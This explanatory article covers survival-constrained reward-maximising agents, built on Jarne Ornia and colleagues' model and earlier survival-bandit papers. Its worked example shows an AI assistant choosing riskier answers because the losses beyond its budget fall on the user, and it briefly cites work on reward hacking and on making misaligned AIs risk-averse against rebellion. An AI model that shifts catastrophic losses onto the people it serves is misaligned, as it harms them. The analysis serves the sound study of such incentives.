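# How survival constraints turn a reward-maximising agent away from what its principal intended

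## What is a survival constraint, and who are the principal and the agent?

A survival constraint is a rule that allows a decision-maker to go on acting only while it has resources left. Animals that must eat and firms that must pay their creditors are under one, and software can be too. Suppose the owner of a small firm puts £10,000 into an account and sets a program to trade with it to make as much money as possible. Some of the trades use borrowed money, so one bad position can cost more than the account holds. The program takes such a position and loses £25,000. The account is now empty, so the program stops, with a recorded loss of £10,000. The owner owes the lender the remaining £15,000.

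The program pursued the goal its owner intended, which was profit. But a program that plans with the stopping rule in mind has no reason to distinguish a loss of £25,000 from a loss of £10,000, since either one empties the account, while the owner has good reason to. The stopping rule also means that an empty account ends all future trades, so a program that plans years ahead may turn down good trades to avoid emptying the account. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) puts both effects into one mathematical model. Its introduction describes a similar case, in which a financial agent stops collecting reward at bankruptcy while a human may remain liable for the debts.

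### Rewards, budgets and ruin

The owner in this story is the principal, the person or organisation that sets the reward and on whose behalf the agent acts. The program is the agent, which chooses actions to maximise the reward it receives. Economists use the same two words for an employer and an employee, or for shareholders and a manager.

A reward is a number attached to an outcome, positive for a gain and negative for a loss. In many models, rewards only need to rank outcomes correctly. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model, they also measure a real quantity, such as money or energy, because each reward changes the agent's stock of resources by that amount. Most actions have uncertain outcomes, so they are compared by expected reward, the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards. A trade that gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4 has an expected reward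 of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40. An agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward is risk neutral.

The agent acts in rounds, and the number of rounds over which rewards add up is the horizon, written T. The agent's running stock of resources is its budget, written b. If it enters round t with a budget of $b_{t-1}$ and receives the reward $r_t$, it leaves the round with

$$b_t = \max(0,\; b_{t-1} + r_t).$$

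Ruin occurs when the budget reaches zero. The agent can then no longer act or collect reward, however many rounds remain. If a loss is larger than the budget, someone other than the agent bears the remainder, which is called the excess loss. In the trading case, the excess loss is the £15,000.

A policy is the agent's complete plan, a rule that specifies an action for every possible budget and round. The odds attached to each action never change, so without the possibility of ruin the agent would have no reason to act differently in round 90 than in round 3. When ruin is possible, a trade that is sensible with 1,000 in the account may be reckless with 10, or unusually attractive to an agent that will never have to pay for the losses.

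The principal and the agent can therefore start from the same rewards but add them up differently. The intended objective is the expected sum of true rewards, with losses counted in full, over the period the principal cares about. The induced objective is what the agent maximises once it takes into account that ruin can stop it.

### From slot machines to survival bandits

The model grew out of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in statistics and machine learning named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine. A player faces a machine with several arms, each of which pays out at random according to its own odds, which the player does not know. In each round the player pulls one arm, sees what it pays, and learns nothing about the others. The aim is to collect as much as possible over T rounds, and the usual measure of failure is regret, the expected shortfall compared with a player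 who pulls the best arm every time. The difficulty is deciding how to divide the rounds between trying arms out and using the one that looks best so far.

In the ordinary bandit problem, the player learns from early losses and always gets to use that information later. *Open Problem* (Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues, 2019) removes that guarantee with a "survival" bandit. The player starts with a budget, each pull can add to it or reduce it, and the game ends if it runs out. The paper leaves open how to define regret when the player has to care about both reward and ruin, whether the problem reduces to a bandit problem that people already know how to solve, and what strategy is best.

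In a budgeted bandit, each pull has a cost separate from its reward. These costs drain the budget until the game ends, and rewards never refill it. Risk-averse bandits steer the player away from arms with erratic payoffs, but they have no budget, so the player cannot be ruined.

Two years later, Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021), in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, worked on the simplest case, in which every pull wins or loses exactly one unit. Each arm is then a copy of a much older puzzle, the gambler's ruin, and its solution gives the probability that a player who starts with budget b and keeps pulling an arm with winning probability p never goes broke:

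$$1 - \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{b} \quad \text{if } p > 0.5, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If an arm wins 55% of the time, a player who starts with 10 units has about an 87% chance of surviving forever, while a player who starts with 1 unit has about an 18% chance.

One simulation had ten arms with winning probabilities from 45% to 55%, a budget of 10 and a horizon of 5,000 rounds. A player who knew the best arm and stuck to it survived 86% of the runs, close to what the formula gives. UCB1, a well-known bandit algorithm that deliberately tries arms it is unsure about, survived 25%. A cruder method, which mostly pulls the arm with the best results so far and occasionally picks at random, survived 37%. Careful exploration helps in the ordinary bandit problem, but it reduced survival here because so much of it took place while the budget was still small.

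*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gave the first answers to the 2019 questions, including a proof that no strategy can keep regret low in every survival bandit. The paper has two applications in mind. In a drug trial, two medicines are the arms, each patient is a round, and the reward is the effect on the patient, which is negative when the treatment fails or the side effects outweigh the benefit. An ethics committee sets a limit B in advance, and the trial stops as soon as the running total falls to −B. In the second application, an investor starts with B, puts money into one of several securities each round, and has nothing left to invest if the budget reaches zero. In both cases B is small compared with the number of rounds, T, which makes the problem hard. Each reward is between −1 and 1, so a player whose budget exceeds T cannot run out even by losing every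 round, and the problem becomes an ordinary bandit.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues kept the budget and the stopping rule but made two changes. First, they assume that the agent knows the odds. This removes the learning problem that all the earlier work had studied, so any remaining strange behaviour cannot come from ignorance or exploration. They list this strong assumption among the limitations of their work, since a deployed system would have only estimates. Second, they add a principal. The earlier papers have one decision-maker with one set of interests, but here the agent acts for a principal, who may bear losses that the agent does not.

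The size of the losses also differs. When the budget is a whole number and every pull changes it by one unit, the last loss brings it to exactly zero and leaves no debt. With rewards between −1 and 1, the last loss can exceed the remaining budget, but always by less than one unit. Jarne Ornia and colleagues allow a single loss many times larger than the budget. Without such large losses, there would be hardly any excess loss, and the trading program's owner would have little reason to object.

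### The assistant example

One small example from Jarne Ornia and colleagues is enough to show most of what the model can do. An AI assistant is helping a person with a complicated problem. After each answer the person is in one of four states, and the rewards are −100 for very dissatisfied, −20 for dissatisfied, 1 for neutral and 10 for satisfied. The assistant can give a vague answer, which amounts to asking for more detail, a moderate answer, which is useful but shallow, or an extreme answer, which goes into great depth. It knows these odds:

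| Answer | Very dissatisfied (−100) | Dissatisfied (−20) | Neutral (1) | Satisfied (10) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Moderate | 0% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 7 |
| Extreme | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 4.5 |

The last column is calculated from the others, giving 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 for the moderate answer and 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 for the extreme answer. If conversations never broke off, the moderate answer would always be the right choice. Its average total over ten rounds would be 70, against 45 for the extreme answer and 10 for the vague one. The extreme answer pleases the user more often than the moderate one. It ranks second only because its failures are so much worse, so its ranking depends on someone counting those failures in full.

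The budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction, and the user leaves when it reaches zero. If the budget starts at 15, a moderate answer that pleases the user raises it to 25. A second moderate answer disappoints and lowers it to 5. A third also disappoints and would take the budget to −15, but the budget stops at zero and the user leaves. The excess loss is the 15 that would have taken the budget below zero. If the third answer had been an extreme one that went wrong, the excess loss would have been 95.

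In this example, the user's patience is the assistant's budget. The user is also the principal, who has to live with the consequences of a terrible answer after the conversation ends. Nobody has measured patience in these units, and real users do not leave at a fixed score. The example is meant to show the arithmetic, which is simple enough to check by hand.

### The reward is right

Most research on unintended AI behaviour starts from a faulty reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines reward misspecification as the case where the training reward doesn't rank outcomes as the true objective does. A system that optimises hard then finds outcomes on which the two rankings disagree.

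The influential paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who cares about several features of the world but sets a reward that covers only some of them. It opens with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. In its worked example, the designers of a content recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four quantities to add up to at most 100. The best division gives each quantity 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the first two raises each to about 7.1 and reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1.

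This example also has a scarce resource, but its role is different. It forces a trade-off by limiting which states of the world the system can bring about, and the system never stops because it has run out. The damage comes from the two terms missing from the objective. If they are restored, the same system arrives at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the general point that if the objective represents the principal's goals completely, the assumption that better optimisation serves the principal is "surely justified".

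Later authors have argued about how much damage a faulty reward does and which faults cause it. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the harm in the 2021 model depends on how far the unmentioned features can fall, and that the model's central condition excludes any principal for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a reward can cause harm even if it leaves nothing out. Their example is a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. An agent that values the other three settings exactly as people do, but wrongly gives the crash the top score, will choose the crash. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that know their environment perfectly and maximise an approximation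 of the designer's true reward. In all of these models, the problem disappears if the agent's reward exactly matches the principal's. In Marklund and colleagues' model this is true by definition, because the agent follows whichever policy maximises its reward.

The assistant's reward function is an exact copy of the user's, so −100 is worse than −20 by the same amount for both. The assistant also has the correct odds and calculates correctly. It can still give a different answer from the one the user would want, because the stopping rule can change which answer maximises the reward.

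Every line of the reward table matches what the user wants. But an assistant with a budget of 10 loses the same 10 in both bad outcomes, so the rewards it experiences no longer rank the two correctly. There is therefore some case for calling this misspecification and saying that a careful principal would have written the consequences of ruin into the objective. A heavier penalty on the worst outcome would not help, because the assistant loses 10 whether the table has −100 or −1,000.

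## What does the agent maximise once losses can stop it?

Under the budget rule, an agent that enters a round with budget b can lose at most b in that round, however bad the reward R is. Jarne Ornia and colleagues define the clipped reward as the resulting change in the budget:

$$\tilde{R}(b) = \begin{cases} \max(-b,\; R) & \text{if } b > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } b = 0. \end{cases}$$

The agent collects nothing in the rounds after ruin. The induced objective is the expected sum of clipped rewards over the T rounds.

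In the earlier conversation that took the user's budget from 15 to 0, the true rewards add up to −30. The clipped rewards were 10, −20 and −5, for a total of −15, which is exactly how far the budget fell. The match is no accident. Each clipped reward is one round's change in the budget, so together they give the final budget minus the starting one:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{R}_t = b_T - b_0.$$

The starting budget is fixed, so the agent maximises its expected final budget, with every run that ends in ruin counted as zero regardless of any debts. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this objective "ostensibly risk neutral", since the designer has asked only for the largest expected total, with no explicit preference for or against risk.

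### Reward now and reward later

To choose well, the agent has to know what a given budget is worth with a given number of rounds left. Write $v_t(b)$ for the expected sum of clipped rewards from round t to the end, when the agent enters round t with budget b. If the reward leaves the budget above zero, the agent collects R in full and enters the next round with b + R. Otherwise it loses b and collects nothing more. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

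$$v_t(b) = P(R > -b)\; E\big[R + v_{t+1}(b+R) \,\big|\, R > -b\big] \;-\; b\, P(R \le -b).$$

Jarne Ornia and colleagues then regroup the pieces, so that everything the agent receives in this round stands on the left and everything it may receive later stands on the right:

$$v_t(b) = \underbrace{E\big[\tilde{R}(b)\big]}_{\text{limited liability}} + \underbrace{\sum_{b' > 0} P(b' \mid b, a)\; v_{t+1}(b')}_{\text{survival}}.$$

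Here a is the action, and P(b′ | b, a) is the probability that it takes the budget from b to b′. The sum leaves out a budget of zero because its value is zero, so the remaining probabilities add up to the chance of surviving the round, which is 0.95 for an action with a 5% chance of ruin.

The limited-liability term encourages gambling. The agent keeps all of any gain but bears at most b of any loss, so an action that could lose more than b is more attractive than it would be if the agent bore the full loss. The survival term usually encourages caution, because a ruined agent forfeits every later round. A 5% chance of ruin reduces its expected future reward by 5 if surviving would bring another 100 on average, and by 50 if surviving would bring another 1,000.

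### The excess loss as a put option

A short identity shows how far the limited-liability term departs from the true reward:

$$\max(-b,\; R) = R + \max(0,\; -b - R).$$

The added part is the amount by which the loss exceeds the budget, or zero if the budget covers the loss, in which case the agent counts the true reward. The trading program counts its reward of −25,000 as −10,000, because the added part is 15,000 (−10,000 = −25,000 + 15,000). On average, the agent values an action in the current round at its true expected reward plus the expected loss that falls on somebody else.

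Payments of this shape are common in finance. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price. It pays the difference if the asset is worth less than that price, and nothing otherwise. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, priced the guarantee that protects a bank's depositors as a put option. If the bank owes D and its assets are worth A, the guarantor must cover any shortfall, so it pays max(0, D − A). Acker and Jacewitz explain in *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* that the guarantor has in effect promised to buy the bank's assets for the amount of its debts.

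The bank's own funds are A − D. If they start at b and change by R, they end at b + R, and the guarantor pays max(0, −b − R), which is the excess loss. The agent's budget at the end of a round, max(0, b + R), has the same form as the payoff to shareholders of an indebted firm, who get whatever is left after the debts, or nothing. *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (Krainer, 1998) describes these shares as a call option, a right to buy, on the firm's assets.

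Option theory also explains why a wide spread of outcomes attracts the agent. Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 and one round to play, and is offered bets that win or lose the same amount with equal probability. Every such bet has a true expected reward of zero. If the stake is 10 or less, the excess loss is zero and the agent is indifferent. If the stake is 30, the agent either wins 30 or loses its budget of 10 while someone else bears the excess loss of 20, so it values the bet at 10. At a stake of 50 it values the bet at 20. Raising the stake above 10 increases the agent's possible gain but not its own possible loss.

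Merton, Billio and colleagues (2013), in *On a New Approach for Analyzing and Managing Macrofinancial Risks*, make the same point about guarantees, which become more valuable when volatility rises even if the assets behind them have not lost any value. Under the standard option-pricing formula with an interest rate of zero, a one-year guarantee on debts of 90, backed by assets worth 100, is worth about 0.7 if the assets have an annual volatility of 10% and about 3.6 if it is 20%. Acker and Jacewitz estimated the cost of insuring four stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to hold a steady value, and found that a larger cushion of assets over debts, which corresponds to the budget in the model, weakens the effect.

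However, the spread has to include losses larger than the budget, and variance alone is a poor guide to whether it does. A fair bet that wins 90 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 10 has more than twice the variance of a fair bet that wins or loses 20 with equal probability. With a budget of 10, the first bet has no excess loss, while the second has an average excess loss of 5.

The agent's protection from losses pays out like a put option but isn't priced like one. In Krainer's example, a $20 share will be worth either $25 or $15, and a put lets its holder sell at $18. Three shares and ten puts pay $75 in either case, so each put must cost $1.14, however likely the share is to rise. Nobody trades the agent's excess losses, so the agent weights them by their actual probabilities. The agent also gets its protection free, whereas banks pay a premium for deposit insurance.

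### The assistant's last answer

Suppose the assistant has one answer left to give and the user's accumulated satisfaction stands at 10. The later rounds are then worth nothing, and only the limited-liability term remains. A moderate answer earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1, for a clipped expectation of 8. An extreme answer earns and loses the same amounts with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, for a clipped expectation of 9. The excess loss accounts for the whole difference from the true figures:

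| Answer | True expected reward | Expected excess loss | Clipped expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 7 | 0.10 × 10 = 1 | 8 |
| Extreme | 4.5 | 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the extreme answer even though its true expected value is lower than the moderate answer's. Both answers earn 10 when they succeed and lose 10 when they fail, but the extreme answer fails half as often, so the assistant chooses it without any preference for long odds.

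The preference lasts well beyond the point at which the budget covers a moderate failure. From a budget of 20 upwards, the assistant counts the loss of 20 in full, so the moderate answer is worth its true 7. The loss of 100 still exceeds any budget below 100, so the extreme answer is worth

$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times b = 9.5 - 0.05\,b.$$

The two are equal when 9.5 − 0.05b = 7, which gives b = 50. In the last round, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at every budget below 50 and the moderate answer at every budget above 50. As the budget grows, the extreme answer's lead over the moderate answer first rises, from 1 at a budget of 10 to 1.5 at 20, and then falls to zero at 50.

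In that calculation, how often the extreme answer fails determines the switching point, provided that each failure loses the agent at least 50. The calculation does not use the −100 penalty, so a heavier penalty would leave the switching point at 50.

### Working backwards from the end

When several rounds remain, the value of an action depends on the budgets it may leave the agent with, and the value of each budget depends on what the agent does later. The agent can solve this by backward induction. It first finds the best last-round action for each budget it might then hold and records the value of that budget. It uses those values to solve the round before, and repeats this until it reaches the present round.

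The assistant's last-round values are 9.5 − 0.05b for positive budgets up to 50, and 7 above that. Suppose it has a budget of 45. If this is the last answer, the extreme answer is worth 7.25 and the moderate answer 7, so it gives the extreme one. If one more answer will follow, the calculation changes:

- The extreme answer is worth 7.25 now. With probability 0.95 it leads to a budget of 55, where the last round is worth 7, and otherwise it ends the conversation. The total is 7.25 + 0.95 × 7 = 13.9.
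- The moderate answer is worth 7 now. With probability 0.9 it also leads to 55, but a failure leaves a budget of 25, where the last round is worth 8.25. The total is 7 + 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8.25 = 14.125.

One extra round is enough to make the assistant choose the moderate answer. Repeating the calculation at other budgets gives a switching point of 40 with two rounds left and 30 with three. With four rounds left, the assistant prefers the extreme answer to the moderate one only at a budget of 20 or less.

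It goes no lower than 20, however many rounds remain. At a budget of 20 or less, either kind of failure ends the conversation and loses the whole budget, while either kind of success adds 10. The extreme answer succeeds more often, so it is the better of the two answers that can fail. Only the vague answer, which never fails, can displace it. As a rough approximation, if the later rounds were worth the same amount W at any budget above zero, then at a budget of 10 the vague answer would be worth 1 + W and the extreme answer 9 + 0.95W. The vague answer would win once W passed 160, or about 23 further rounds at 7 a round. The actual switch requires more remaining rounds than that, because a satisfied user also leaves the assistant with a budget of 20, while a vague answer leaves it with 11.

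A good policy therefore has to take account of the budget and the time left, but nothing else. In a given round, the assistant's best answer changes at a budget of 50, and with a budget of 45 it changes between the last two rounds. How the agent reached its budget doesn't affect what can happen next, so the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model for choices in which the present state contains all the relevant information. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, since a random mixture of actions is worth the average of their values and cannot beat the best of them. With finitely many outcomes and rounds, there are finitely many budgets to check, and the computation grows only polynomially with the number of rounds.

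Limited liability and time interact similarly in contract theory. *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026) studies a contract with a fixed end date under which the agent's pay cannot fall below a minimum. Early in the contract, a bad shock can still reduce the value of the agent's remaining prospects so far that the contract ends inefficiently, and the principal has to guard against this. The paper finds that limited liability and the end date together have an effect that neither has alone.

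The last-round values fall as the budget rises, from 9 at a budget of 10 to 7 at 50. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that in the last round of any such problem, a larger budget never increases the remaining reward, because a richer agent has more to lose. The agent still has no reason to make itself poorer, since these values leave out the budget it already holds. With that budget included, an assistant that enters the last round with 10 has an expected final budget of 19, and one that enters with 50 has an expected final budget of 57.

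The same calculation shows why one agent can be both reckless and timid. An assistant that enters the last round with a budget of 1 can expect to finish with 10.45, while one with a budget of 0 finishes with nothing. Losing that last unit in the round before therefore lowers its expected final budget by 10.45, and the drop would be larger if more rounds remained. Any loss beyond that unit doesn't lower it further.

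### Three ways of describing a choice

Jarne Ornia and colleagues sort the agent's choices into types. A risk-neutral choice has the highest expected reward. A survival-seeking choice has the highest probability of avoiding ruin, either in the next round (short-term) or up to the horizon (long-term). A risk-seeking choice has the highest value of

$$E[R \mid R \ge 0] \times P(R \ge 0),$$

which is the expected reward with every loss replaced by zero. In the assistant example, each description picks out a different answer:

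| Type of choice | What it compares | Vague | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | Expected reward | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Survival-seeking (short-term, budget 10) | Chance of surviving the round | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Risk-seeking | Expected reward with losses set to zero | 1 | 9 | 9.5 |

The agent maximises its expected final budget throughout. The types describe which simpler rule would have led to the same choice, and the agent does not adopt them as goals. When the budget b is smaller than every possible loss, the expected clipped reward equals the risk-seeking figure minus b times the probability of a loss, so the two converge as the budget approaches zero. A choice can also fit more than one type. If the assistant had a fourth answer that satisfied the user every time, giving it would be risk neutral, survival-seeking and risk-seeking at once.

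Economists normally define risk aversion and risk seeking by the curvature of a utility function, which measures how much a person values each amount of money. If each extra pound is worth less than the one before, the curve bends downwards and the person is risk-averse, preferring a certain £50 to an even chance of £100 or nothing. If the curve bends upwards, the person is risk-seeking. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that their types do not match these definitions. Their agent values every unit of its final budget equally, so its utility function is a straight line.

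AI safety research also uses "risk-averse" in its usual sense. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that AI companies consider making their systems risk-averse about resources, so that a misaligned system would prefer a reliable payment for cooperating to a risky attempt at rebellion. It favours constant absolute risk aversion, under which a person who turns down a bet when poor would turn down the same bet when rich. The survival-constrained assistant does not behave this way, since in its last round it gives different answers at budgets of 45 and 55.

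Ordinary risk aversion also would not restore the moderate answer when the budget is low. In the last round, at any budget b up to 20, the moderate and extreme answers lead to the same two final budgets, b + 10 and zero, and the extreme answer reaches b + 10 more often. An assistant that cares only about its final budget, and prefers more to less, will therefore choose the extreme answer over the moderate one however risk-averse it is.

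## When does the agent play safer than intended?

An agent that expects to earn a lot later has a strong reason to avoid ruin now. Whether that changes its choices depends on its budget, how many rounds remain and what it would have to give up to be safe.

### Large budgets

Survival makes no difference to the agent's choice when its budget is large enough. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove in their Lemma 1 that every round has a budget at or above which the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward. The proof works backwards from the last round, where a budget that covers the largest possible loss leaves nothing to clip, so the agent counts every reward in full. One round earlier, twice that budget is enough, because even the worst loss leaves enough to cover another. With n rounds left, n times the largest reward or loss is enough. For the assistant, that is a budget of 100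 for the last answer, 200 with two answers left and 1,000 with ten.

The guaranteed level therefore shrinks as the end approaches. This level is cautious because it rules out ruin under any sequence of answers, and the assistant needs much less. The assistant's real threshold instead rises, from 20 when the end is far off to 50 in the last round, as the switching points found earlier show.

By the same reasoning, the survival bandit of Riou and colleagues becomes an ordinary bandit once the budget exceeds the number of rounds left. A player who doesn't know when the game ends can never tell whether that point has come, so the player has to stay careful for longer and earns less reward.

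### The price of surviving the next round

Theorem 1 concerns smaller budgets. Suppose one action, â, gives the best chance of surviving the next round at every budget. Its survival gap over another action a is the difference between their chances of surviving the round. At a budget of 20 or less, the vague answer survives with certainty and the extreme answer with probability 0.95, so the gap is 0.05. Let $\hat\beta$ be a survival gap that â is sure to have over every other action at all budgets up to some low level. Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the most clipped reward that the agent could give up in this round by choosing â at those budgets. Finally, let $\overline{v}_{t+1}$ and $\underline{v}_{t+1}$ be the highest and lowest values that any budget can have in the next round, and let G be the gap between these two values. The agent chooses â at these low budgets if

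$$\hat\beta\,\overline{v}_{t+1} \;\ge\; \hat\varepsilon + G.$$

On the left is the future reward that the better odds of survival protect. On the right are the reward given up now and the gap between the best and the worst future that a surviving agent can have. The second item is there because the proof assumes the least favourable case, in which the risky action leads to the best possible budget and the safe action to the worst. (The lowest value has to be taken over positive budgets only. A budget of zero is worth nothing, and including it would make the condition impossible to meet.)

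Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that the condition holds when the horizon is long enough. The best value grows with every round added, but the gap between the best and worst values need not, because an agent can usually escape from a low budget in a few rounds and then play normally. As a share of the best value, the right-hand side of the condition then falls towards zero, so even a tiny survival gap is enough for the agent to put survival first.

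### Climbing out of a low budget

The assistant can safely get out of a low budget by giving the vague answer, which always adds 1. The rough arithmetic below assumes that an assistant with a budget above 20 earns 7 a round from then on, and it ignores later setbacks.

At a budget of 20, the extreme answer has a clipped expectation of 8.5 and the vague answer 1, so the agent gives up 7.5 by playing safe. It also avoids a 5% chance of losing about 7 for every remaining round, which is an expected loss of 0.35 per round. The vague answer therefore has the higher expected total reward when more than about 21 rounds remain. The threshold may be somewhat higher because a successful extreme answer also leaves the agent with a larger budget.

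At a budget of 1, safety costs much more. The assistant needs 20 vague answers to reach 21, but only two successful extreme ones. The safe climb earns 20 over 20 rounds that could have earned 140, a sacrifice of 120. The two extreme answers get there quickly but fail 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²). With n rounds left, the comparison is

- safe climb: 20 + 7(n − 20) = 7n − 120
- two extreme answers: 0.9025 × (20 + 7(n − 2)) − 0.0975 × 1 ≈ 6.32n + 5.3

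and the safe climb pays only from about 185 rounds. A budget of 10 is hardly better. One extreme and one vague answer lead to 21 in two rounds, against eleven for the safe route, which pays from about 180.

These figures agree with the computed policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues report that the assistant always gives the extreme answer when the horizon is short, and stops doing so once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. At longer horizons, it gives vague answers at low budgets to build up the user's trust, and moderate answers at budgets above 20. At one point they associate caution with large budgets as well as long horizons, but in this example and in their closing discussion, caution occurs at small budgets.

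Theorem 1 correctly predicts that the agent will become cautious, but not when, because it is much less precise than the calculation it summarises. The value of a budget of 1 is at least about 120 below the best value, and the reward given up can be as much as 8.45. The theorem's condition therefore holds only when 0.35n is at least 128.45, which takes about 367 rounds. This is roughly twice the number at which the safe climb becomes worthwhile.

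### When there is no safe way out

The example depends heavily on the vague answer being perfectly safe. Suppose it annoys the user 1% of the time, and each annoyance lowers the budget by 20. The vague answer is still the safest in any single round, whatever the budget. But 20 vague answers in a row now have about an 18% chance of failing (1 − 0.99²⁰), while two extreme answers still have a 9.75% chance. An assistant with a budget of 1 and a very long future should therefore give the extreme answer, even though it is five times as likely to end the conversation in the next round.

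However many rounds are added, the value of a budget of 1 stays at least 9.75% below the best value, because no route out of that budget succeeds more than about 90% of the time. Similarly, in the gambler's ruin, no extension of the game brings the prospects of a player with 1 unit up to those of a player with 10. The survival gap between the vague and extreme answers is now only 4%, too small to meet the condition in Theorem 1.

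A long horizon gives the agent an incentive to survive to the end, and the best way to do that may be to take one larger risk instead of a small risk many times. The agent therefore won't necessarily choose whatever is safest now.

Theorem 2 deals with this longer view. Let $\hat{P}$ be the probability of surviving to the horizon if the agent starts with â and plays optimally afterwards, and let $\hat\nu$ be its average total reward in the runs that survive. Let P and ν be the same quantities for another action. Since every run that ends in ruin has a clipped total of −b, the value of starting with â is $\hat\nu\hat{P} - b(1-\hat{P})$, and the agent prefers it to the other action if

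$$b\,(\hat{P} - P) \;\ge\; \nu P - \hat\nu\hat{P}.$$

The left side is the long-term survival gap multiplied by the budget, which is the extra budget that the safer start saves on average. The right side is what the safer start gives up in the runs that survive, weighted by how often runs survive. Jarne Ornia and colleagues divide both sides by the budget and state the condition as a minimum survival gap, $\hat\beta \ge \hat\varepsilon_t / b_t$.

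If the assistant has one answer left and a budget of 20, the vague answer saves 0.05 × 20 = 1 and gives up 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 in reward, so the assistant prefers the extreme answer. If n more rounds at 7 each follow, the reward given up falls to 8.5 − 0.35n, which drops below 1 after about 21 rounds, as in the earlier estimate. With enough further rounds it becomes negative, because the vague answer makes the assistant more likely to survive and so earns more overall.

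The inequality is exact when it compares two actions at one budget, but for the same reason it predicts little. Checking it requires knowing how often the agent will survive after each action and what it will earn, and anyone who knows that can compare the two values directly. The inequality is mainly useful for explaining a choice after the calculation.

### What the caution costs

Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure the loss by comparing the agent's expected clipped total with the total from taking the best action every round without any risk of ruin. They call the difference regret but reverse its usual sign, so a negative figure means the agent earns less than this benchmark.

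For the assistant, limited liability makes the figure positive when the budget and the horizon are both small. As the horizon grows, the figure turns negative, and it is most negative at the lowest budgets, where the assistant has to give vague answers for many rounds. At high budgets it approaches zero. By the rough arithmetic above, the climb from 1 to 21 loses about 120 in total, which is 0.6 a round over 200 rounds but only 0.12 over 1,000. The total loss from caution is fixed, so the loss per round becomes small when the horizon is long enough.

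The second test is a randomly generated problem with ten actions. Each action has four possible rewards, drawn at random from the whole numbers from −20 to 20 and given random probabilities. The average rewards run from −12.02 to 8.11, and the second-best action averages only 3.37. As in the first test, the agent gains from limited liability at very short horizons, then quickly falls behind the benchmark as it turns to actions that earn less but let it survive more often.

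In this problem, however, the shortfall grows linearly with the horizon. Jarne Ornia and colleagues attribute this to the agent choosing cautiously when its budget is low, but caution alone would not explain linear growth, since an agent that has built up its budget can go back to the best action. Early ruin would explain it, because an agent that fails early 10% of the time loses an average of 10% of the benchmark reward in every later round. The result comes from a single random draw, so it shows that the assistant's pattern can occur elsewhere but not how common it is.

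### When the agent has to learn the odds

So far the agent has known the odds, but the players in the earlier survival-bandit papers have to learn them, and each unfamiliar arm they try risks some of the budget.

Riou and colleagues prove that no policy achieves sublinear regret in every survival bandit. Sublinear regret means that the total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which good algorithms achieve in the ordinary bandit problem. In survival bandits, every policy faces some odds under which another policy would earn more by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. This is because a few bad early pulls can end the game, losing the player nearly all the reward they could have earned.

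For a sensible policy and a long game, they give an informal approximation:

$$\text{expected reward} \;\approx\; P(\text{never ruined}) \times \text{expected reward without the budget rule}.$$

Each percentage point of survival probability is worth about 1% of everything the player could earn. Most of the danger comes early, because a player who has survived $\sqrt{T}$ rounds has usually built up a budget of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the remaining risk is small. A good policy should therefore focus on survival first and reward afterwards.

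The two aims may call for different arms. One of their simulations has three arms, a starting budget of 9 and 20,000 rounds. The last column below uses the gambler's-ruin formula, adjusted for pulls that leave the budget unchanged:

| Arm | Lose 1 | No change | Win 1 | Average reward | Chance of ruin if always pulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 13% |
| Second | 5% | 85% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
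| Third | 60% | 0% | 40% | −0.20 | 100% |

A player who knew these odds and always pulled the first arm would earn about 1,730 on average. Always pulling the second would earn about 1,000, with almost no risk. Pulling the second arm until the budget reached 30 and then switching to the first would be better, earning about 1,970 with a 0.3% chance of ruin. This is the same pattern as the assistant's vague answers followed by moderate ones.

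A player who doesn't know the odds cannot plan the switch. Riou and colleagues' solution begins with a family of policies called EXPLOIT, which divide the starting budget among the arms and stop pulling any arm that has used up its share. The player goes broke only if every arm uses up its share. If each arm gets 3 units, the first uses them up with probability 0.51, the second with probability 0.125 and the third with certainty, so the chance of ruin is the product of the three, about 6.4%. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can lower the chance of ruin below this product under some odds without raising it above the product under others.

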